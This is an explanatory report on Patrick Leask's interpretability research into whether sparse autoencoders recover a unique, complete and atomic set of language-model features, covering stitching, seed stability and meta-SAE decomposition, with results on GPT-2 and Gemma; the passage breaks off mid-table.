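# Patrick Leask on whether sparse autoencoders find canonical features

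## Sparse autoencoders, the idea of canonical units, and Leask's work

Patrick Leask is a doctoral researcher at Durham University who works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internals compute its answers. Much of his work concerns whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool in the field, find a definitive list of a language model's basic concepts, one that is complete and whose entries can't be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) conclude that SAEs do not. They moved entries between SAEs of different sizes and found that the small ones lack information, and they broke many entries of a large one into simpler parts.

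### Why single neurons are poor units

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Explaining the model requires breaking these activations into parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that the volume of the space containing the activations grows exponentially with the length of the list, so nobody can search or catalogue that space unless it can be broken into parts that make sense individually.

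The obvious piece is the neuron, a single number in the list, and early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would have a clear meaning. Some do, but many don't. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer can learn very little from seeing one fire.

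The usual explanation is superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, and each feature gets a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a direction for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction is active. When they looked for a matching neuron, they found only one with any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and it had one Arabic example and eighteen English ones.

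Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each respond to only one kind of input, but gave up. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on the first kind only, the network gets that kind right and has to guess among three tokens on all the others. Its average loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that fires on two kinds gives better predictions, so training will tend to produce it even without superposition. The remaining option is to take an ordinary model and look for the directions afterwards.

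### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network of simple design that researchers train on a language model's activations, usually at one layer. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

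$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE's dictionary has $m$ entries, called latents, indexed by $i$. For each latent, the encoder has a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, also with $n$ numbers, and a single offset $b_i$. It takes the dot product of $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}$, which means multiplying them number by number and summing the products, and then adds the offset. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values; in the simplest design, it sets them to zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the activation of latent $i$, and the latent is active when its activation is above zero. The list of all $m$ activations is $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by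 its decoder direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, and adds the result to the reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset.

A latent is a part of the SAE, and a feature is something the language model represents. This report keeps the two terms distinct because the dispute is about whether latents match features.

Training adjusts the encoder vectors, the decoder directions and the offsets to lower this loss:

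$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Researchers report the mean squared error (MSE), an average of such distances over many inputs. In the second term, $S$ measures how far the description is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs add the third term, with its own weight $\alpha$, to revive latents that have stopped firing.

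A dictionary with more directions than the vector has numbers can reconstruct the same vector equally well through infinitely many sums, most of which would mean nothing to a reader. The sparsity term narrows the choice by favoring sums of few directions. But for the best dictionary of a given size, a closer reconstruction requires more active latents, so there is a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

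In the simplest SAEs, $S$ is the sum of the latent activations, known as the L1 norm. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the decoder directions at length 1. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead limited the average number of active latents per input to $k$ across a batch. Their SAE could use a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

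Two numbers describe the finished SAE. The dictionary size, $m$, is how many latents exist, and researchers simply choose it. L0 is how many are active on an average input, and they control it through $\lambda$ or $k$. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, with the same sparsity penalty each time:

| Dictionary size | L0 | MSE |
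|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The dictionary grows 128-fold, while the number of active latents barely changes after the first few doublings. Each doubling lowers the error by less than the one before, and no row stands out as the right dictionary size. The loss also doesn't measure whether a human can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that did, found none they were happy with, and relied instead on reading through latents by hand and on several partial measures.

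### What "canonical" means

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that the set has only one version, complete means that it contains all the necessary features, and atomic means that none of its units can be divided into smaller ones.

An example they take from the researcher Lewis Smith shows how these can differ. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), each with its own direction, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, uses a single "blue square" latent.

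- The nine-latent dictionary is complete but not atomic. It covers every input, yet "blue square" plainly divides into "blue" and "square".
- Remove "triangle" from the six-latent dictionary and the remaining five latents are still atomic, but the set is no longer complete.
- Completeness doesn't bring uniqueness either, since the six latents and the nine both reconstruct every input perfectly.
- A unique answer can still be the wrong one. If every training run with room for nine latents settled on the nine combinations, the result would be perfectly repeatable and not atomic.

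The last case is plausible because the sparsity term favours combinations. The six-latent dictionary needs two active latents per input, while the nine-latent one needs only one. The L1 penalty is also lower for combinations. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for "blue" plus "square" is 1 + 1 = 2, while the penalty for a single latent that points along their sum is √2, about 1.41. Training can therefore lead an SAE with enough latents to learn combinations even when the underlying network represents colour and shape separately.

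These definitions are informal. "All necessary features" doesn't specify what the features are necessary for, and the paper gives no mathematical test for any of the three properties. Its experiments can check consequences of these properties, namely whether a larger dictionary holds information that a smaller one lacks and whether a latent breaks up into parts that a person can recognise.

### The hope for "true features"

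The idea that SAEs might find such a list comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. As the dictionaries grew, broad latents gave way to families of narrower ones, an effect they named feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits; one with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. To explain this, they conjectured that behind all these dictionaries lies "some idealized set of features", which training would find if the dictionary could be as large as one liked. A larger dictionary would then represent the same "true features" in more detail than a small one.

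They had some evidence that the features were more than a product of the method. They trained a second language model from a different random starting point, fitted an SAE to it, and matched each latent in the first dictionary to its nearest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, against 0.46 for matched neurons. This is decent evidence that SAEs pick up something repeatable, though a correlation of 0.72 also means that the two dictionaries differed noticeably.

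Leask and colleagues read the conjecture as a claim that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, which seems fair. The conjecture describes an idealised set of features that training would approach, and such a set is unique and complete. Bricken and colleagues had also described features as a basic set of directions from which more complex ones can be made, which is close to atomicity. But Bricken and colleagues were much more cautious than the phrase "true features" suggests. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description, and they allowed that on some theories there may be no correct number of features.

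The conjecture mattered to anyone trying to reverse-engineer a model. With the correct list of features, a researcher could trace how much each one contributes to an output, watch for a feature that matters for safety, or change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. If finding that list only required a larger SAE, the remaining work would be expensive but straightforward. Bricken and colleagues expected much of the field's agenda to depend on engineering and scale, and estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters. If the conjecture is false, a larger SAE would produce a different dictionary, perhaps a more useful one, but not the final list of features.

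Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They also note that they studied only two language models, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, and no very large SAEs.

### Leask's background and papers

Leask worked in industry as a software engineer for four years before turning to research. His doctoral supervisor is Noura Al Moubayed at Durham University, which still listed him as a postgraduate student in computer science in August 2026. He began his work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 in MATS 6.0, a round of the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established mentors. His mentor was Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher. As of 2026 he is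 also an Astra fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, under Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute.

Nearly everything he has published is joint work, and his share in it varies:

- November 2023: *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, a preprint he co-wrote before the SAE work. It is the earliest item on the timeline that AI Forensics, a research project he belongs to, keeps of his output.
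- July 2024: *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post on the Alignment Forum to which he and Bart Bussmann contributed equally. It introduced the method of moving latents between SAEs.
- August 2024: *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs*, a post with Bussmann and Nanda about how latents for days, months and years are arranged.
- August 2024: Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask, Bussmann and Michael Pearce were joint first authors.
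- December 2024: two papers at workshops of the NeurIPS conference. He was first author of *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, which grew out of the July post, and second author of the BatchTopK paper.
- December 2024: *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a post about SAEs that nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Bussmann built the system and ran the experiments; Leask took part in early discussions and project meetings. He is not an author of the 2025 conference paper by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues on the same design.
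- April 2025: the paper on canonical units, at the ICLR conference, with Leask and Bussmann as equal first authors. Pearce, Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Al Moubayed, Lee Sharkey and Nanda were the other authors.
- July 2025: *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA), at the ICML conference. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists Leask first, followed by Nanda and Al Moubayed. ITDA is an alternative to the SAE that describes an activation as a sparse sum of stored activations from other prompts.

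## Are the dictionaries complete and unique?

A larger SAE reconstructs activations better than a small one. Its extra latents can describe the same things in finer detail, as in the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues observed, or represent things that the small SAE leaves out. A small dictionary is coarse but complete if larger SAEs only split its latents, and incomplete if they also add latents with no counterpart in it.

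### How a weekday latent splits

In *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda looked for latents about dates in the GPT-2 SAEs. The smallest SAE, with 768 latents, had one weekday latent, which fired on all seven day names. The largest, with 98,304, had ten weekday latents, one for each day and three that fired on every day. The researchers assigned a latent to a day only if that day's name was the most strongly activating token in each of the latent's top 20 examples.

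They then compared decoder directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Latents for the same day clustered together across SAE sizes, and the smallest SAE's only weekday latent lay near the mean of all the weekday latents.

A loss based on squared error should put it about there. Let $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_7$ be the vectors that the language model uses for the seven days, and suppose the days are equally common. An SAE with one latent to spare for weekdays has to add roughly the same vector $\mathbf{u}$ each time, and the total error

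$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} \lVert \mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2$$

is smallest when $\mathbf{u}$ is the mean of the seven. The leftover part, $\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{u}$, is the information about which day it is. The small SAE loses that information unless its other latents happen to supply it, and seven separate latents recover it. So even plain splitting can add information.

Months split in much the same way, but years were messier. Only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents covered ranges, or patterns such as the start and end of decades. When Leask, Bussmann and Nanda included these broader latents, the years ran counter-clockwise around the plot, with a latent's angle corresponding to its date and its distance from the centre to how specific it was.

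Latents not directly about years also fell into rough historical order by angle. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order had errors ("medieval" and "fascism" were placed at about the same date), and the plot labels only latents that a person could date, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But no single latent corresponded to the timeline. If GPT-2 does represent historical time as a direction, the dictionary captures that direction only in how its latents are arranged.

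### How stitching works

Leask and colleagues used SAE stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary comes from splitting a smaller dictionary's latents and how much is new. Stitching moves latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Each latent keeps its encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as before.

The method starts by finding the nearest relative of each latent in the larger SAE. For latent $i$, with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}}$, this means computing its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE and keeping the highest value:

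$$s_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}} \rVert}$$

A latent is novel if $s_i$ is below a threshold (0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs). Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent.

Novel latents can go straight into the smaller SAE, but reconstruction latents have to replace the similar latents already there, because otherwise the SAE would add much of the same information twice. To decide which latents to exchange, Leask and colleagues linked each latent in the small SAE to every latent in the large one whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold. They swapped each connected group as a unit, replacing the small SAE's latents with the large SAE's. In the weekday case, one latent would come out and several would go in.

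Each SAE also has its own fixed offset, and the stitched SAE uses a weighted average of the two. The averaging hardly matters because the offsets were nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.997).

### What the small dictionary lacks

The most detailed results compare the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 were novel, or 43%. In their July 2024 post on stitching, Bussmann and Leask added every latent to the smaller SAE on its own and recorded whether the reconstruction error went down or up:

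| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents helped the smaller SAE, so it lacks something they supply. Adding all 657 at once cut its error by almost 10%.

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE are one for words like "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30) and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30). None of these means "make sure". When the "make sure" latent is active, the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher. Bussmann and Leask saw the same pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

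About a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Adding the novel latents cuts the error by almost 10%, which closes only about half of the gap between the two SAEs' errors (2.72 and 2.22). The rest has to come from swapping in reconstruction latents, so these also carry some new information, as the weekday case suggests. Counting only novel latents therefore probably understates what the small dictionary lacks.

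Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to ones with 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Adding latents raised L0 and swapping lowered it, but both reduced the error on average. The team could also move smoothly between two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection. Bussmann and Leask got similar results with two SAEs on Pythia-410M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

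### The Frankenstein SAE

If novel latents improve a small SAE, one could keep collecting them. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding every latent whose similarity to all those already collected was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and called the result a Frankenstein SAE. The version with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

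The Frankenstein SAE has a much higher L0 than an ordinary SAE of similar size, because latents are added to it but never removed. With 1,425 latents (the original 768 plus the 657 novel ones), it had 53.1 active on an average token, against 39.5 for the ordinary SAE with 1,536. With 10,485 latents it had 109.7, against about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error and a higher L0. They argue that the latents should stay as interpretable as before, because each fires on exactly the same examples. That seems reasonable for each individual latent, but anyone interpreting the larger Frankenstein SAE still has to make sense of about 110 latents per token.

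The same concern applies to the 10% cut in error, which came with about 50% more active latents. The table above helps address it, because adding reconstruction latents also increases activity, yet most of them made the error worse. To reduce error, an added latent has to supply something that was missing, not just increase activity.

### Does incompleteness carry over to large SAEs?

The labels "novel" and "reconstruction" depend on a threshold that Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. They chose 0.7 because it was near the point where most latents switched from lowering the error to raising it. For the Gemma SAEs, that point was nearer 0.4, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 there. So the share of novel latents cannot be compared across models.

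The threshold can also put similar cases on opposite sides. Suppose seven single-day directions all have the same cosine similarity $c$ to each other, and the small SAE's weekday latent points along their mean. Each day then has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+6c)/7}$ to that latent. If $c$ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.76 and the days are reconstruction latents. If $c$ is 0.3, it is 0.63 and they are novel, although the same kind of split produced them. Similarly, a latent that merges two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each and just passes as a reconstruction latent, while one that merges three has 0.58 and counts as novel, even if the small SAE already has all three parts. But adding such a latent should usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 did so. The finding that the small dictionary is incomplete therefore looks well supported for this pair of SAEs.

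It's a bigger step to conclude that SAEs in general are incomplete. If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about true features is right, small dictionaries should lack some of them, so we should expect to find novel latents in a larger SAE. It would be evidence against the conjecture if novel latents kept appearing no matter how large the SAEs became.

Of the 23,040 latents in the SAEs of sizes 1,536 to 12,288, about 42% were different enough to be added to the Frankenstein SAE. For the next two SAEs, with 24,576 and 49,152 latents, the share was about 40%. So the share of new directions barely fell over a 64-fold range of dictionary sizes. Some of these may be combinations of three or more old directions, since nobody tested them one at a time, and the Frankenstein SAE got worse without retraining once it had latents from too many sizes. But there is no sign of a size at which a dictionary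 would be complete.

The trend could still change in SAEs much larger than these, but any SAE that is practical to train will probably be incomplete. Anthropic's 2024 report *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, in a passage quoted in the post *Domain-specific SAEs*, that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of about a billion working latents. Finding all the features would then require much more computing power than training the language model did. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, so a concept that rare would most likely never have appeared.

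### Do two training runs agree?

Uniqueness can be tested more directly by training two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the setting that determines the random numbers an SAE starts from. If the dictionary is unique, both should end up with the same latents.

In an appendix, Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Taken alone, this is decent evidence for uniqueness. Their case against uniqueness comes from how the dictionary changes with size.

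Paulo and Belrose (2026) report a much lower figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. Two SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30% of their features. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

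The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Leask and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B |
| Activations | Residual stream (the running vector that all layers update) | Output of one feedforward layer |
| Dictionary size | Smaller (the GPT-2 set runs from 768 to 98,304) | 131,000 |
| SAE design | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Rule for a match | Nearest decoder direction above 0.7; several latents may share one match | One-to-one pairs that agree for encoder and decoder, both above 0.7 |
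| Matched | 94% | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats this as a stricter measure than nearest-match similarity and reports the two separately. Paulo and Belrose found that counting nearest matches instead left the share of shared features essentially unchanged, which suggests that the matching rule doesn't explain their result.

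The design of the SAE matters more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and applied the 0.7 rule from Leask and colleagues. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, and then compared designs:

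| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older L1 design was far more repeatable than TopK when the model, dictionary size and matching rule were the same, though it reconstructed the activations less well. So the 94% figure is probably right for the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, but too optimistic for the TopK designs that have since become common.

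Dictionary size explains some of the remaining gap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they increased the number of latents, which fits poorly with the idea that bigger dictionaries approach one true list. Overlap also fell as more latents were active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case on Pythia-70M with three seeds. About 64% of latents reappeared in both other runs when $k$, the number active per token, was 64, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents at $k = 256$ hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% reappeared.

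### Why more data does not settle it

Longer training makes SAE dictionaries more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, though the reconstructions were already close to the reference's with the smaller samples. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations nearly as well as each other with mostly different dictionaries, so a low error is not evidence that an SAE has found the right one. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

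Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. A run on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same latents as a run on all of it if both runs have the same underlying objective, their samples come to represent that objective accurately, training reaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same latents apart from their order. More data satisfies the second condition. The last condition is uniqueness itself, which the theorem assumes.

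Either of the last two conditions could fail. Paulo and Belrose blame training, because the loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves) and different seeds lead to different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues point to a lack of uniqueness. They found that unstable latents lie in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run. To see if this could cause the instability, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently in each run.

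Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way, but the calendar years may be a natural example. They lie along a curve with no obvious places to divide it, and SAEs of different sizes divide it into different ranges.

Unstable latents matter little for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. But a dictionary from a single run still leaves out concepts that a person would recognise. One unmatched latent in Paulo and Belrose's experiments fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. If two dictionaries of the same size each contain sensible latents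 that the other lacks, neither is complete.

The stable latents seem to reflect something in the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated tests still rated many of the latents as interpretable. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at $k = 64$. They could also predict fairly well from a single run which latents would reappear. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. To the team's surprise, latents in crowded regions were more stable.

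Gerasimov and colleagues even built a dictionary mostly out of latents that recur across runs. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates at the 0.7 threshold, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. This is close to the Frankenstein recipe, but it combines SAEs trained from different seeds instead of SAEs of different sizes, and it keeps the dictionary at a fixed size. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE.

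## Are the latents atomic?

A latent can have one clear meaning and still have parts. Researchers call a latent monosemantic if the inputs that activate it share a single recognisable meaning, and atomic if it has no simpler parts. A "blue square" latent is monosemantic but not atomic, because it combines "blue" and "square". In many checks on SAEs, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and looks only for a shared meaning, so "blue square" would pass easily.

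In the stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues found signs that larger SAEs contain many such latents. Unlike latents produced by plain feature splitting, some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

### When sparsity rewards combinations

In the example with three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favours nine combined latents over six separate ones, although this requires a bigger dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so we should expect more combined latents in large SAEs, which have room for them.

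Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, though. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, and each input contains three of each. With a separate latent for each colour and each shape, six are active. A simple encoder scores every latent on its own, so with combined latents it would activate one for each of the nine pairings of a colour and a shape that are present, which is less sparse. The language model also doesn't have to use the sparsest dictionary. A later layer might respond to "blue square" as a unit, and training an SAE on the activations of one layer can't show whether it does.

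Training for sparsity favours combined latents most strongly when one feature always implies another. Albert Einstein, for example, is always a scientist, famous and German-born. An SAE could fire a separate latent for each of these whenever his name comes up, but it is sparser to fire one Einstein latent whose decoder direction already includes all three.

### BatchTopK

To look for parts inside latents, Leask and colleagues needed an SAE that could use one part for some latents and many for others. BatchTopK allows this because it fixes only the average number of active latents per input. It pools the activations of all $b$ inputs in a training batch, keeps the $b \times k$ largest and sets the others to zero.

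This creates a problem after training, because whether a latent fires on one input would depend on which other inputs happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold at test time. They take the smallest positive activation that survives in each of a number of batches and average them:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\right]$$

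Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch and $z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $i$. A latent then fires only if its activation exceeds $\theta$.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. It also did less damage to the language model's predictions when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. Compared with JumpReLU, BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better at every $k$, but did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$. Its practical advantage over JumpReLU is that users set the average number of active latents directly, while JumpReLU users have to try different penalties to get the number they want. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could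 interpret the latents. Every SAE trained for *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

### Taking latents apart

A meta-SAE sees no text and no activations, only the decoder directions of another SAE. For each latent $j$, it looks for a short sum that rebuilds the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{d}_j \approx \mathbf{c}' + \sum_{k} g_k(\mathbf{d}_j)\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $g_k$ is its activation, and $\mathbf{c}'$ is a fixed offset. If the nine coloured-shape latents were the data, six meta-latents with two active at a time would reconstruct them exactly.

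Leask and colleagues used the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, which gave them one training example per latent. SAEs are usually trained on far more examples, so the team went through the data 2,000 times. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per latent on average, and it explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions.

The Einstein latent split into six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents often include one for spelling. For example, a rugby latent had meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.

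Examples like these are easy to pick by hand, so the team also ran a matching test on 1,000 random latents. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that meta-latents carry meaning, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from the latents on which that meta-latent was active, including the one being tested. That probably helped only a little, since each meta-latent was active on about 85 latents on average.

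Many of the meta-latents also closely match latents in the GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents, which was trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from smaller SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Large-SAE latents thus look like sums of small-SAE latents. But meta-SAEs and small SAEs group the large SAE's latents differently. In the August 2024 post that introduced meta-SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues linked latents of the large SAE that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked latents that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links agreed.

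They also trained a meta-SAE on all eight GPT-2 SAEs together to see what happens when a latent splits. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" had one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into several latents that kept this meta-latent, and most of them had others too. The latent for "talk" as a noun also had a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the one for "talk" at the start of a sentence had one for imperatives. They suspect that training on all the SAEs together exaggerates this pattern, because directions for broad concepts recur across the SAEs and so get their own meta-latents.

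### Moving Tokyo towards Paris

If meta-latents are real parts, changing one should change one aspect of what the language model does. In their August 2024 post, the researchers tested this on facts about cities. GPT-2 was too weak to write out the facts reliably, so they compared the log-probabilities it gave to possible answers, such as "Japan" and "France" for Tokyo's country.

The large SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris one changed all four attributes they tested to Paris's values. They then edited the Tokyo latent by removing its meta-latents for cities, for names starting with T and for Japan, and adding one from the Paris latent that covers features of Romance languages, such as accents. The table shows how far Tokyo's answer led Paris's, calculated from their log-probabilities. A negative number means Paris's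 answer was ahead.

| Attribute | Unmodified | Whole latent swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
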